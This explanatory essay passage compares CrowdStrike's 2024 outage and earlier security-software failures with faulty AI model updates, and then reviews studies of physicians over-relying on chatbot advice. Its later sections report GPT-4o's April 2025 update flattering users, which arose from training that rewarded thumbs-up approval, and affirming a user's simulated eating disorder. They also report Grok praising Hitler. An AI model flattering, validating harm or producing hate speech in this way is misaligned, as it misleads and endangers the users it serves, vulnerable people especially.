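The factors affect one another. After a similar failure in 2010, the head of a computer forensics company estimated that each PC would need about 30 minutes of manual work, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. At that rate, 20 technicians would need 25 hours to fix 1,000 crashed PCs but only half an hour to fix ten. A small first stage therefore also shortens the recovery, so the table probably understates its benefit.

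### Why depth has no fixed share of the blame

In this example, moving the crash to user mode removes 99 percent of the loss, and so does starting the rollout with a small first stage. The factors multiply, so bringing any one of them close to zero brings the loss close to zero. The percentages therefore aren't shares of the blame, and together they add up to 198 percent. The loss can't be divided among the factors, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height.

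The value of each remedy also depends on which others are already in place. In the example, moving to user mode saves about $8.4 billion if the supplier has done nothing else. If the supplier already releases updates to 1 percent of machines first, only $85 million is still at risk, so the same move saves about $84 million.

An analyst can divide the difference in cost between two outages among the factors that caused it. If one outage costs 100 times as much as another because it affects ten times as many machines for ten times as long, each factor contributes equally to the gap. But these shares depend on which outage is chosen for comparison.

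The lack of staged releases was the easiest factor to change. CrowdStrike had a system for them running by 6 August 2024, 18 days after the outage. Microsoft's platform for user-mode security software took more than two years to reach general release, and Falcon was not due to use it until 2027. Customers using a second vendor would have to spend extra money and staff time every year.

Which factor was unusual depends on the comparison. The effects of depth stand out when the outage is compared with faulty updates to ordinary software, because most of those do not stop the whole machine, and most machines that do stop work again after a restart. But other security products are also deeply integrated, and some had failed before without causing a worldwide outage.

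### McAfee's update of April 2010

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released a detection data file, number 5958, that wrongly identified a Windows program as a virus. The program, svchost.exe, runs many of Windows' own services. McAfee's software blocked and quarantined it, which made the machine shut down, according to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. ITBusiness.ca reported that affected computers restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

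In both the McAfee failure and the 2024 outage, new detection data, with no new program code, disabled computers that people then had to repair by hand. But McAfee's program followed its instructions and removed a file Windows needed, rather than crashing. Running it in user mode would not have helped if it had kept the power to quarantine system files.

The McAfee update also hit similar kinds of victims. APH Networks' *McAfee apologizes for antivirus update disaster* (2010) lists Intel, hospitals in Rhode Island, police in Kentucky and the University of Michigan's medical school. One reader of DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* wrote that the update had disabled the computers of almost all of the 600 users in a company's head office and call centres.

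Far fewer machines failed, though. McAfee said the fault had affected less than half a percent of its business customers but would not say how many machines that was. IEEE Spectrum reported that some outsiders guessed as many as 300,000, which is half a percent of the 60 million business users McAfee claimed. Fortune (2024) wrote that the update had knocked out "millions of computers", but this does not fit the estimates made at the time. If 300,000 is right, the 2024 outage hit about 28 times as many machines.

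McAfee had more users than CrowdStrike, so the number of users cannot explain why its faulty update did less damage. The fault affected only Windows XP with Service Pack 3, which an analyst at the research firm Gartner estimated had half of the business market. McAfee also told eWEEK, a technology magazine, that companies were safe if they had left one optional scanning setting off, which was the default.

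The chance that a reached machine fails therefore depends on how likely it is to meet the conditions for the fault, and how likely the fault is then to stop it. Deeper integration raises only the second likelihood. In 2010 the fault was likely to stop a machine that met its conditions, but few of the machines it reached did. Both likelihoods were high in 2024, because the faulty rule could crash any Windows machine with a recent enough sensor, whatever its owner had installed or switched on.

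### What McAfee learned

Jason (2010), in *Follow-up*, described a briefing that a McAfee engineer gave to angry customers a month later. For a government defence project, a colleague had changed the company's test environment to match the customer's computers, and nobody had changed it back. This hid the fault on the affected version of Windows. McAfee also could not withdraw the file quickly, because it had already copied it to many servers. CrowdStrike withdrew its file faster in 2024, although 78 minutes was still too long.

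McAfee promised three rounds of testing before each release, the last on its own IT department's machines. It also planned to list important system files that its software must not remove. It advised customers to delay each new file or try it on a few machines first. Some customers asked for a feature that would download each file to test machines and wait, perhaps four hours, before installing it everywhere else. CrowdStrike's newer content settings provide part of what those customers wanted.

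Jason asked what would happen if everybody delayed, a problem that customer settings still cannot solve on their own.

Fortune notes that George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's founder, was McAfee's chief technology officer in 2010. CrowdStrike's leadership therefore almost certainly knew of the danger, though this does not show that Kurtz was responsible for either company's release process. IEEE Spectrum also noted that McAfee seemed to have made similar promises after another false alarm in 2008.

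### Linux crashes in spring 2024

Falcon itself had brought down computers months before the outage. An employee of a civic technology lab wrote on the forum Hacker News that on 19 April 2024 a CrowdStrike update left all the lab's Debian Linux servers unable to start. According to Computing's *CrowdStrike updates caused Linux outages in April*, CrowdStrike acknowledged the bug a day later, and some weeks after that told the lab it had not tested that Debian setup. The details come from one anonymous customer, and there is no sign that the fault spread widely.

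In May, servers running Falcon began to freeze when administrators upgraded them to Rocky Linux 9.4, another version of Linux. In a customer notice, Red Hat describes the same problem in its own closely related system and traces it to an eBPF program. eBPF lets user-mode software run small programs inside the Linux kernel, which first checks that they are safe. The crash record in the notice ends inside that check.

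CrowdStrike denied that one of its updates had caused these crashes and blamed a bug in Linux, which Linux developers later fixed. The crash record supports this, since a safety check ought to be able to reject a program without crashing. The record also shows that user mode offers incomplete protection, because a user-mode program can still halt a machine by making a request that triggers a fault in the kernel. The sensor was running in user mode, and people in the Rocky Linux forum thread *Crowdstrike* fixed the problem by switching it to kernel mode. One of them noted that Falcon then ran with reduced functions.

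The frozen servers were as unusable as the Windows machines in July, but the damage stayed small. The crashes began only when administrators upgraded, which they did at different times, and users on the forum could still start their servers with the previous kernel.

### Do small failures warn of large ones?

The Debian failure gave little warning of the July fault itself. It showed that CrowdStrike's list of test systems was incomplete, whereas the template type behind the July outage had passed automated tests on every supported version of Windows. The failure was a better warning about the risk of releasing updates to customers' important machines without first trying them on a few. There is no public evidence that CrowdStrike changed how it released content between April and July.

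Small failures are also too common for each one to signal a disaster. More than a year after the outage, Simpson (2025), in *Kernel Panics Caused by CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor on Rocky Linux*, described crashes that he traced to memory corruption by Falcon's kernel module. Red Hat has a separate notice about crashes in that module on much older versions of its operating system.

After a small failure, it is more useful to ask what limited the damage. In 2010 the limit was mainly the version of Windows, in April 2024 it was apparently an unusual setup, and in May 2024 it was the pace at which administrators upgraded. None of these limits applied to channel file 291.

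### Monoculture

The monoculture argument is mainly that computers with the same software can all fail in the same way. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied it to Windows in *CyberInsecurity*, when Windows ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers. They wrote that a spare machine protects against a random breakdown, but not against a flaw that the spare also has. To protect against a shared flaw, an organisation needs different kinds of machine, much as a farmer grows more than one crop in case of blight.

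The outage bears this out, because a hospital whose main and backup servers both ran Falcon on Windows could lose both at once. Geer and colleagues were mostly worried about worms, malicious programs that spread from one computer to the next. Diversity also helps when each sensor gets a faulty file from the vendor, as happened with CrowdStrike.

Their proposed limit would not have helped much. They wanted no operating system to run on more than 50 percent of the machines in a critical industry or a government. CrowdStrike had 18.5 percent of the endpoint security market in the second quarter of 2023, according to Canalys figures cited in The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages*. A similar limit on security software would have allowed more than twice that share in the market as a whole.

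A sector may rely heavily on a product even if the product's overall share is modest. An essay published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, asks whether all the hospitals in a region should use the same software, since an outage could then leave none of them able to help the others. Parametrix's count of affected companies included every airline in the Fortune 500, which suggests that Falcon was unusually common among airlines, though Southwest said it was flying normally.

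The Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, objects that faults could become more frequent with more vendors. If a single vendor causes an $8.5 billion outage once every ten years, the average cost is $850 million a year. If two vendors split the market and each fails once every ten years, there are twice as many outages, each costing half as much, and the average is still $850 million a year. Having more vendors reduces the damage from the worst outage but does not necessarily lower the long-run cost, which will rise if smaller vendors test less carefully.

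But losses probably grow faster than the number of crashed machines. When half the hospitals in a city fail, ambulances can go to the other half, and technicians from one company can help at another, so two outages of half the size do less harm than one large one. This argument is much stronger for emergency services than for office work that people can catch up on the next day.

In 2006 Microsoft announced an easier form of diversity. Windows Vista would arrange code differently in each machine's memory, so that an attack designed for one machine might fail on another. Geer felt "total vindication", according to eWEEK's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). This kind of diversity did not help in 2024. The two published crash dumps contain different invalid addresses, but both machines halted.

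### Market pressure

Raghavan and Schneier (2024), in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, attribute the outage to economic incentives. In their view, a business software supplier profits from being essential, having deep access to its customers' systems and employing as few people as possible. Its customers save money by not paying for backups. The resulting systems are cheap to run until something breaks, and then the supplier pays only a fraction of the cost.

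Later lawsuits support the last point. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects its contract to cap any payment to Delta at a small fraction of the airline's claimed loss. The Foundation for American Innovation counters that CrowdStrike did suffer in the market, where its share price fell by a quarter. Raghavan and Schneier regard such falls as temporary.

Raghavan and Schneier are less convincing on staged releases. They argue that releasing the update to 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, then everyone would have prevented a major failure, but that an executive would correctly judge this too expensive. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases within weeks of the outage, apparently without sending fewer updates. They were thinking of complex software that can take months to release properly, but detection rules are evidently much cheaper to stage. Microsoft, which sells competing security software,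 was already staging its own detection data.

Market pressure better explains why so many customers lacked spare equipment and staff, which cost money every year and may never be needed. The USENIX essay adds that regulation plays a part. Companies buy products like Falcon partly to satisfy security rules, because an auditor can easily confirm that a product is installed, while showing that a network is well designed takes much more work. The rules therefore steer customers towards a few suppliers and lead them to install more software on each machine.

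None of this adds a fifth factor to the product. It helps to explain why the existing ones were so large.

### Tight coupling or carelessness

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows so quickly or automatically that people have no time to intervene. Tight coupling is similar to integration depth but broader, since it also describes things like an airline schedule.

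Tight coupling describes the outage well. Sensors applied the new rule almost at once, the machines halted before anyone could react, and cancelled flights soon led to more cancellations. Complexity describes it less well, because the coding error was simple and a single suitable test would have exposed it.

Perrow also thought that most serious accidents are avoidable and come from bad management, too few resources and pressure to produce, as the USENIX essay notes. The essay relies on CrowdStrike's preliminary review and leaves open which kind of accident this was. The later root cause analysis makes bad management look more likely, because CrowdStrike never ran the July rules on a test machine. Pressure to produce is harder to establish, because the company has not said whether its engineers had targets for speed or had ever asked for slower releases.

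Bugs can reach customers even when engineers are careful. Bernardi and colleagues mention one in Amazon's DynamoDB database that had survived extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing. CrowdStrike's fault was far easier to find, and other companies had met the general problem before. About 20 years earlier, the internet company Akamai had used a method it called crash rejection to deal with faulty configuration files that crashed its software. The USENIX essay notes that software engineers have no agreed body of knowledge through which to pass on such methods.

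There is strong evidence that CrowdStrike's careless release of the update let the fault out and allowed it to reach so many machines. Microsoft also writes that a reliability problem like this one can cause widespread outages without safe deployment practices, though as the maker of Windows it has an interest in directing attention to how CrowdStrike released the update. An equally careless release of a word processor might have annoyed millions of people, but it would not have stopped their computers from starting.

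The USENIX essay compares the outage with one at Datadog, a company that monitors other companies' computer systems. In March 2023, an automatic update reached Datadog's Linux machines around the world within a short time and made many unavailable. Its staff had to do a good deal of work to restore them. Datadog had apparently left an old update channel switched on by mistake, whereas CrowdStrike sent content to everyone at once by design. In both cases, the damage came from sending an update quickly to machines that could not recover on their own.

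### Weak recovery

Some customers, most visibly Delta, also recovered badly, so customers' own systems and decisions mattered. But those factors mainly explain why some organisations suffered more than others. United recovered much faster than Delta and still cancelled about 1,500 flights.

Preparation reduces the loss per hour of an outage as well as its length. Ryanair boarded passengers with paper lists, according to the USENIX essay. The essay recommends realistic drills so that staff learn to work without their computers.

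Deep integration made the repair a manual job, but how long it took also depended on how many people the employer provided to do it. The essay mentions, without confirming it, a widely shared post about a lone engineer who had to recover 2,000 servers. At half an hour per server, the job would take one person 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. Twenty engineers could finish in 50 hours.

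## What happens when a widely used chatbot gets a faulty update

In April 2025 the American AI company OpenAI released a faulty update to ChatGPT, a chatbot that about 500 million people used each week. The update made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default AI model, flatter people and agree with them far too readily. This fault, known as sycophancy, did not crash any computers. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

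### How training rewarded flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model. OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large amount of data and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, OpenAI scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

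The April update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

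Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. An honest answer might score 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 10. If the main signal makes up 90 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.7 to 6.4. If it makes up only 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.6 to 6.8, and training makes flattering answers more common. OpenAI has not published its real weights, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

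In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier, shorter post, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People can press thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer, before they find out whether the advice was any good.

CrowdStrike traced its crash to a missing input and a missing bounds check. OpenAI has given only an early assessment that several changes may each have contributed to its faulty update. It had no single faulty line of code to correct, because training makes small adjustments to a vast number of values inside a model.

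### The tests it passed

OpenAI tested its update much more thoroughly than CrowdStrike tested the July rules. It gave the model fixed sets of questions to check its maths, coding, conversation and personality. Its safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could do with the model, but also included questions about topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

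The results were generally good, and people in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to return to it daily.

But none of the tests that could have stopped the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet added their work to its release checks. Its rival Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

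The A/B test could not fill this gap because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then judged the result by that approval. CrowdStrike had made a similar mistake when its engineers and its validator both relied on a definitions file with the wrong number of inputs.

Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model in what the company calls a "vibe check", and some of them said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy.

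On either account, OpenAI had a warning and released the update anyway because trial users liked it. It later described the decision as "the wrong call". As far as is known, CrowdStrike had no such warning about its July rules, because nobody there had seen them run.

### Four days instead of 78 minutes

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Complaints started immediately. The company monitored feedback and usage for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended.

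Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot company adds to every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Goldman (2025) reported that by the morning of 30 April, OpenAI had announced that the rollback was complete.

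OpenAI's faulty version was in general use for about four days, roughly 70 times as long as CrowdStrike's faulty file was available. But every user had a working replacement once OpenAI finished its rollback, whereas most of the CrowdStrike repair work had not begun when the company withdrew its file.

CrowdStrike could look for a sudden drop in the number of connected machines. OpenAI's servers kept running normally, and its measurements had been encouraging, so it needed people to read the chatbot's answers and object to them. Many did because the flattery was so exaggerated, but a subtler change in the same direction might have lasted much longer.

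OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even when it could not measure that behaviour precisely. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had mentioned the April update on X, but the company had expected the change to be subtle and had told users little about it. OpenAI said it would now announce even small updates and their known limitations.

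### 500 million users and 8.5 million machines

OpenAI estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and it repeated that figure in its first post on the faulty update. This is about 59 times the number of Windows machines that crashed in July 2024.

The 8.5 million is the number of machines that failed, while the 500 million is the number of people who used ChatGPT at least once in a week. They included students checking a French verb and cooks looking for a recipe, for whom some extra flattery made little difference. Some would not have opened ChatGPT during the four days, and others may have chosen a different model. A fair comparison would need the number of people harmed by the faulty answers, which nobody has measured.

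A crashed airline server can strand thousands of passengers, but a bad answer from ChatGPT usually affects only the person who asked and perhaps a few others.

To match the outage's total of $8.5 billion in the simplified calculation, the ChatGPT update would have to cost users an average of $17 each. If 999 out of 1,000 users lost nothing, the remaining one would have to lose $17,000.

Money is also a poor measure of the harm that most worries doctors. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that constant validation is especially risky for people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5 to 15 percent of the population. Later in 2025, after replacing GPT-4o with a newer default model, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Many of them may have been ill before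 they used ChatGPT, so this is not a count of people it harmed, but it does give an idea of how many vulnerable people a change in the chatbot's tone can reach.

### What harm can be traced to the update

Some of the most alarming replies went to people who were testing the chatbot. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied by praising the hunger. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the updated model endorsing harmful statements. These examples show that the model could give such answers, but not how often people in real trouble received them.

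Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. They reported harm throughout the spring and summer of 2025, not only during the four days of the faulty update. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

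The lawsuits against OpenAI also cover a much longer period. In February 2026 a California judge agreed to have 12 of them handled together. In the original request, on file in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT's whole design was dangerous. They object to its memory for intimate details, human-like manner and constant availability, as well as its sycophancy. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

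In several of these cases, the dates rule out the April update as the cause. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025) describes a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. They allege that he died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. OpenAI began the faulty release 13 days later. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's denial, in which the company blames any harm at least partly on Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT.

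Other deaths came long after the rollback. Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old man in Colorado, died in November 2025, and his mother's suit refers to conversations from late that year (CBS News, *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*). LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports on conversations that turned harmful only in January 2026.

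Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, died in July 2025, so she could have used the faulty version. But in her lawsuit, Carrier's mother alleges that Carrier had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts about 41 times since January 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. The update was in general use for four days of those 18 months. In the complaint, reproduced in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the mother blames OpenAI's deliberate design of GPT-4o, not one faulty release.

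No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a lawsuit to proceed over the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. The judge was deciding whether the suit could run alongside a similar one in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

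To connect a particular injury to the April update, an investigator would need conversations from those few days and evidence that the previous version would have answered differently. OpenAI could test this by giving both versions the same conversation many times. The difference might be small, because the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman complained about "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one the company had just restored. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

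The evidence therefore suggests that GPT-4o had a longer-running problem, which the April update made worse for a few days. It does not show that those days were harmless, because someone who left a job that weekend after too much encouragement from the chatbot would have had little reason to suspect a software fault and report it.

### Grok's sixteen hours

Three months later, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had a much more visible fault. Grok replies publicly to users on the social network X, and on 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the problem began with a software change at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July.

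The change brought back some old instructions to the chatbot. xAI looked for the harmful ones by removing different lines and comparing the results. It blamed one that told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, and others that told it to match the tone of a post and keep its reply engaging. If a discussion already contained hate speech, these instructions could lead Grok to produce more of it. The company noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and disabled the chatbot after the change had been live for 16 hours. It later removed the old code and published Grok's new system prompt.

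Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to another possible influence, a line xAI had added to Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI did not include this line among those it later blamed. Czopek also thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed.

*Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (KOST 103.5, 2025) reports that xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". CrowdStrike had similarly distinguished its program from its content updates. Both companies had changed only the material that their main software read, but the harm depended on how that software handled it. In Grok's case, the model responded to a few lines about tone and frankness by praising Hitler.

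### Faults that took weeks to find

A slightly worse answer to a coding question is much harder to spot than a blue error screen or a post that praises Hitler. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025.

The earliest fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers made the fault more common, and it affected 16 percent of requests in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many messages misdirected, because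 the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server.

On 25 August a faulty setting began putting out-of-place characters into some answers. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the reply, or an obvious error in code.

The third fault came from a compiler, the software that turns program code into instructions for a chip. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing from a list of likely next words, and the compiler's error could remove the most likely word from that list. Anthropic had unknowingly hidden the error with a workaround in December 2024, then removed the workaround in late August 2025, believing it had fixed the underlying problem. CrowdStrike's coding error had also stayed harmless for months, until a new rule exposed it.

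Anthropic normally releases changes to a small group first, which CrowdStrike did not do. This did not help here, because a staged release stops a fault only if somebody notices it early. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not investigate until late August. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic declared the problem resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

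Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in spring 2026, when three changes to Claude Code made its work worse. On 4 March the company reduced how long the tool's models thought by default, to avoid long delays, but it reversed this on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude seem forgetful. On 16 April it told Claude to keep its messages short, and the quality of its code fell, so it withdrew the instruction four days later.

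The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing. Only a broader set of tests revealed the damage, with a 3 percent drop on one of them. A drop that small is easy to miss on a short test. If a model usually solves 80 out of 100 tasks, its score will typically vary by about 4 tasks through chance, so a drop of 3 would not stand out. With 10,000 tasks, the typical variation is about 40, so a drop of 300 would be obvious.

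Users can sometimes gather more evidence than the company. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model was reasoning less and starting to edit sooner. Anthropic did not confirm her whole analysis, but the symptoms she found were close to those Anthropic described. InfoQ adds that Anthropic's staff had missed the faults partly because they were using different versions of the tool.

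| Fault | What people could see | Time until withdrawal or first fix |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's channel file 291 | Computers that stopped working | 78 minutes |
| Grok's old instructions | Offensive public posts | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o update | Exaggerated flattery | About 4 days |
| Claude's faulty setting | Occasional stray characters | 8 days |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days |
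| Claude requests on the wrong servers | Worse answers to a few requests | 30 days |

Six faults are too few to establish a rule, and the companies did not all respond with the same urgency. A fault that affects only 0.8 percent of requests would also be hard to find even if each bad answer were obvious. Still, the order fits the idea that companies find faults faster when the signs are plain. Someone who receives a poor answer usually has nothing to compare it with and may assume the question was difficult.

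### How an update to a model reaches its users

ChatGPT's models run on computers that OpenAI controls. A user's phone or browser sends the question and displays the answer, so OpenAI can replace the model without installing anything on the user's device. After the April update, a user posting in the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* asked to see a list of changes before each update was "downloaded and installed", and to be able to defer or decline it. The request was reasonable, but the model change did not involve a download that users could decline.

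Many businesses reach the same models through an API, which lets their own software send text to a model and receive the answer. They can often choose a version with a fixed date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and keep it until the supplier retires it. This version pinning is stricter than what CrowdStrike offered for its sensor in 2024, because the chosen model stays the same when new versions are released. ChatGPT used its own custom version of GPT-4o (Willison, 2025). A company that had pinned the August 2024 version for its customer service would not have received the flattering version.

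When the supplier retires a pinned version, the business has to move to a newer one and test its software again.

Whether a faulty update affects a company can depend on how the company accesses the model. In spring 2026, Claude Code users received three faulty changes, but Anthropic says its API was unaffected. A company whose own software called the same models directly through the API would therefore have avoided them.

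Pinning would not have protected that company from the faults of August 2025. Those faults were in the servers and software that run the models, so a customer could request the same version of Claude as before and get a worse answer. The risk depended partly on where the customer bought access. At its worst, the routing fault affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, but only 0.18 percent through Amazon's. CrowdStrike's customers had a similar problem in 2024, when their version settings controlled updates to the sensor but not to its content.

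### What a rollback can undo

To withdraw the GPT-4o update, OpenAI needed a copy of the earlier model and enough computers to run it. It then moved users' requests from the faulty model to the earlier one. Nobody had to visit users or find their recovery keys, because the faulty model had never been on their devices.

The faulty update also left ChatGPT's servers running, so OpenAI could change the system prompt on Sunday night and replace the model the next day. The faulty Falcon update, however, crashed the computers that had to download the fix. If an update had crashed ChatGPT's servers, users would have lost the service, but OpenAI's own engineers could have repaired them.

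A rollback changes only the answers people receive afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that the faulty model could encourage anger and impulsive decisions. If it encouraged someone to send a furious email to an employer on Saturday, restoring the earlier model on Tuesday did not bring the email back. The same applies to money already spent, or to a doctor's appointment cancelled after false reassurance.

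Those people may never have learned that they had anything to reconsider, because a bad answer that pleases the user is harder to notice than a crashed computer. OpenAI explained the fault publicly, but neither of its posts mentions contacting users who had asked for advice on health or money during those days.

Some of the flattering replies also remained in ChatGPT. Users who reopened a conversation from that weekend could still see them, and the restored model would use them as context for its next reply.

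## How well people catch bad advice from AI

People could ignore the flattering answers ChatGPT gave in April 2025, a choice nobody had with channel file 291. But being able to ignore a model's advice protects people only if they usually notice when it is wrong.

The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that users reject. If a model gives 1,000 wrong answers, users act on 100 of them at a catch rate of 90 percent and 400 at 60 percent. A better model does not always reduce the number of wrong answers users act on. Suppose a company halves the wrong answers to 500, but users come to trust the model more and their catch rate falls from 90 to 60 percent. They then act on 200 wrong answers, twice as many as before.

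Someone who rejects everything a model suggests catches all the bad advice but gets no benefit from the model, so studies also need to measure how often people accept good advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes people catch less bad advice.

### Physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations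 for three of the cases.

Physicians given error-free AI recommendations averaged 84.9 percent for the quality of their reasoning, while those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 percent. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group was right in about 62 percent of the cases where its advice was flawed.

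NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

The trial compared physicians given wrong advice with physicians given correct advice, rather than with physicians given none. Even a physician who spotted every error would have lacked the help the other group received, so automation bias may explain only part of the gap between the groups. The published averages also do not show how often physicians caught the errors.

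In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA and could change their own. CORA is a language-model system that searches medical texts and cites its sources.

In 48 cases, a physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of those cases, or 64.6 percent, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 78 percent. At 64.6 percent, people would act on about 354 of 1,000 wrong answers.

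The figure leaves out cases where the physician was already wrong when CORA gave a wrong answer. The study's counts imply that this happened 44 times and that none of those physicians ended up with the right answer. In total, CORA gave wrong advice 92 times. The physicians were right in 48 of those cases before seeing the advice and in 31 afterwards.

Physicians who ask a chatbot before forming their own opinion may do worse still, because they have no earlier answer to defend.

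Even so, CORA helped much more than it harmed. After seeing its answers, physicians corrected 110 mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Banning CORA to prevent the harmful changes would have left these physicians with more wrong answers.

### Safeguards that helped and safeguards that did not

CORA's citations were meant to let physicians check its answers. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting citations at random, so the questions that had them may also have been harder. Still, a citation that looks relevant can make a wrong answer more convincing.

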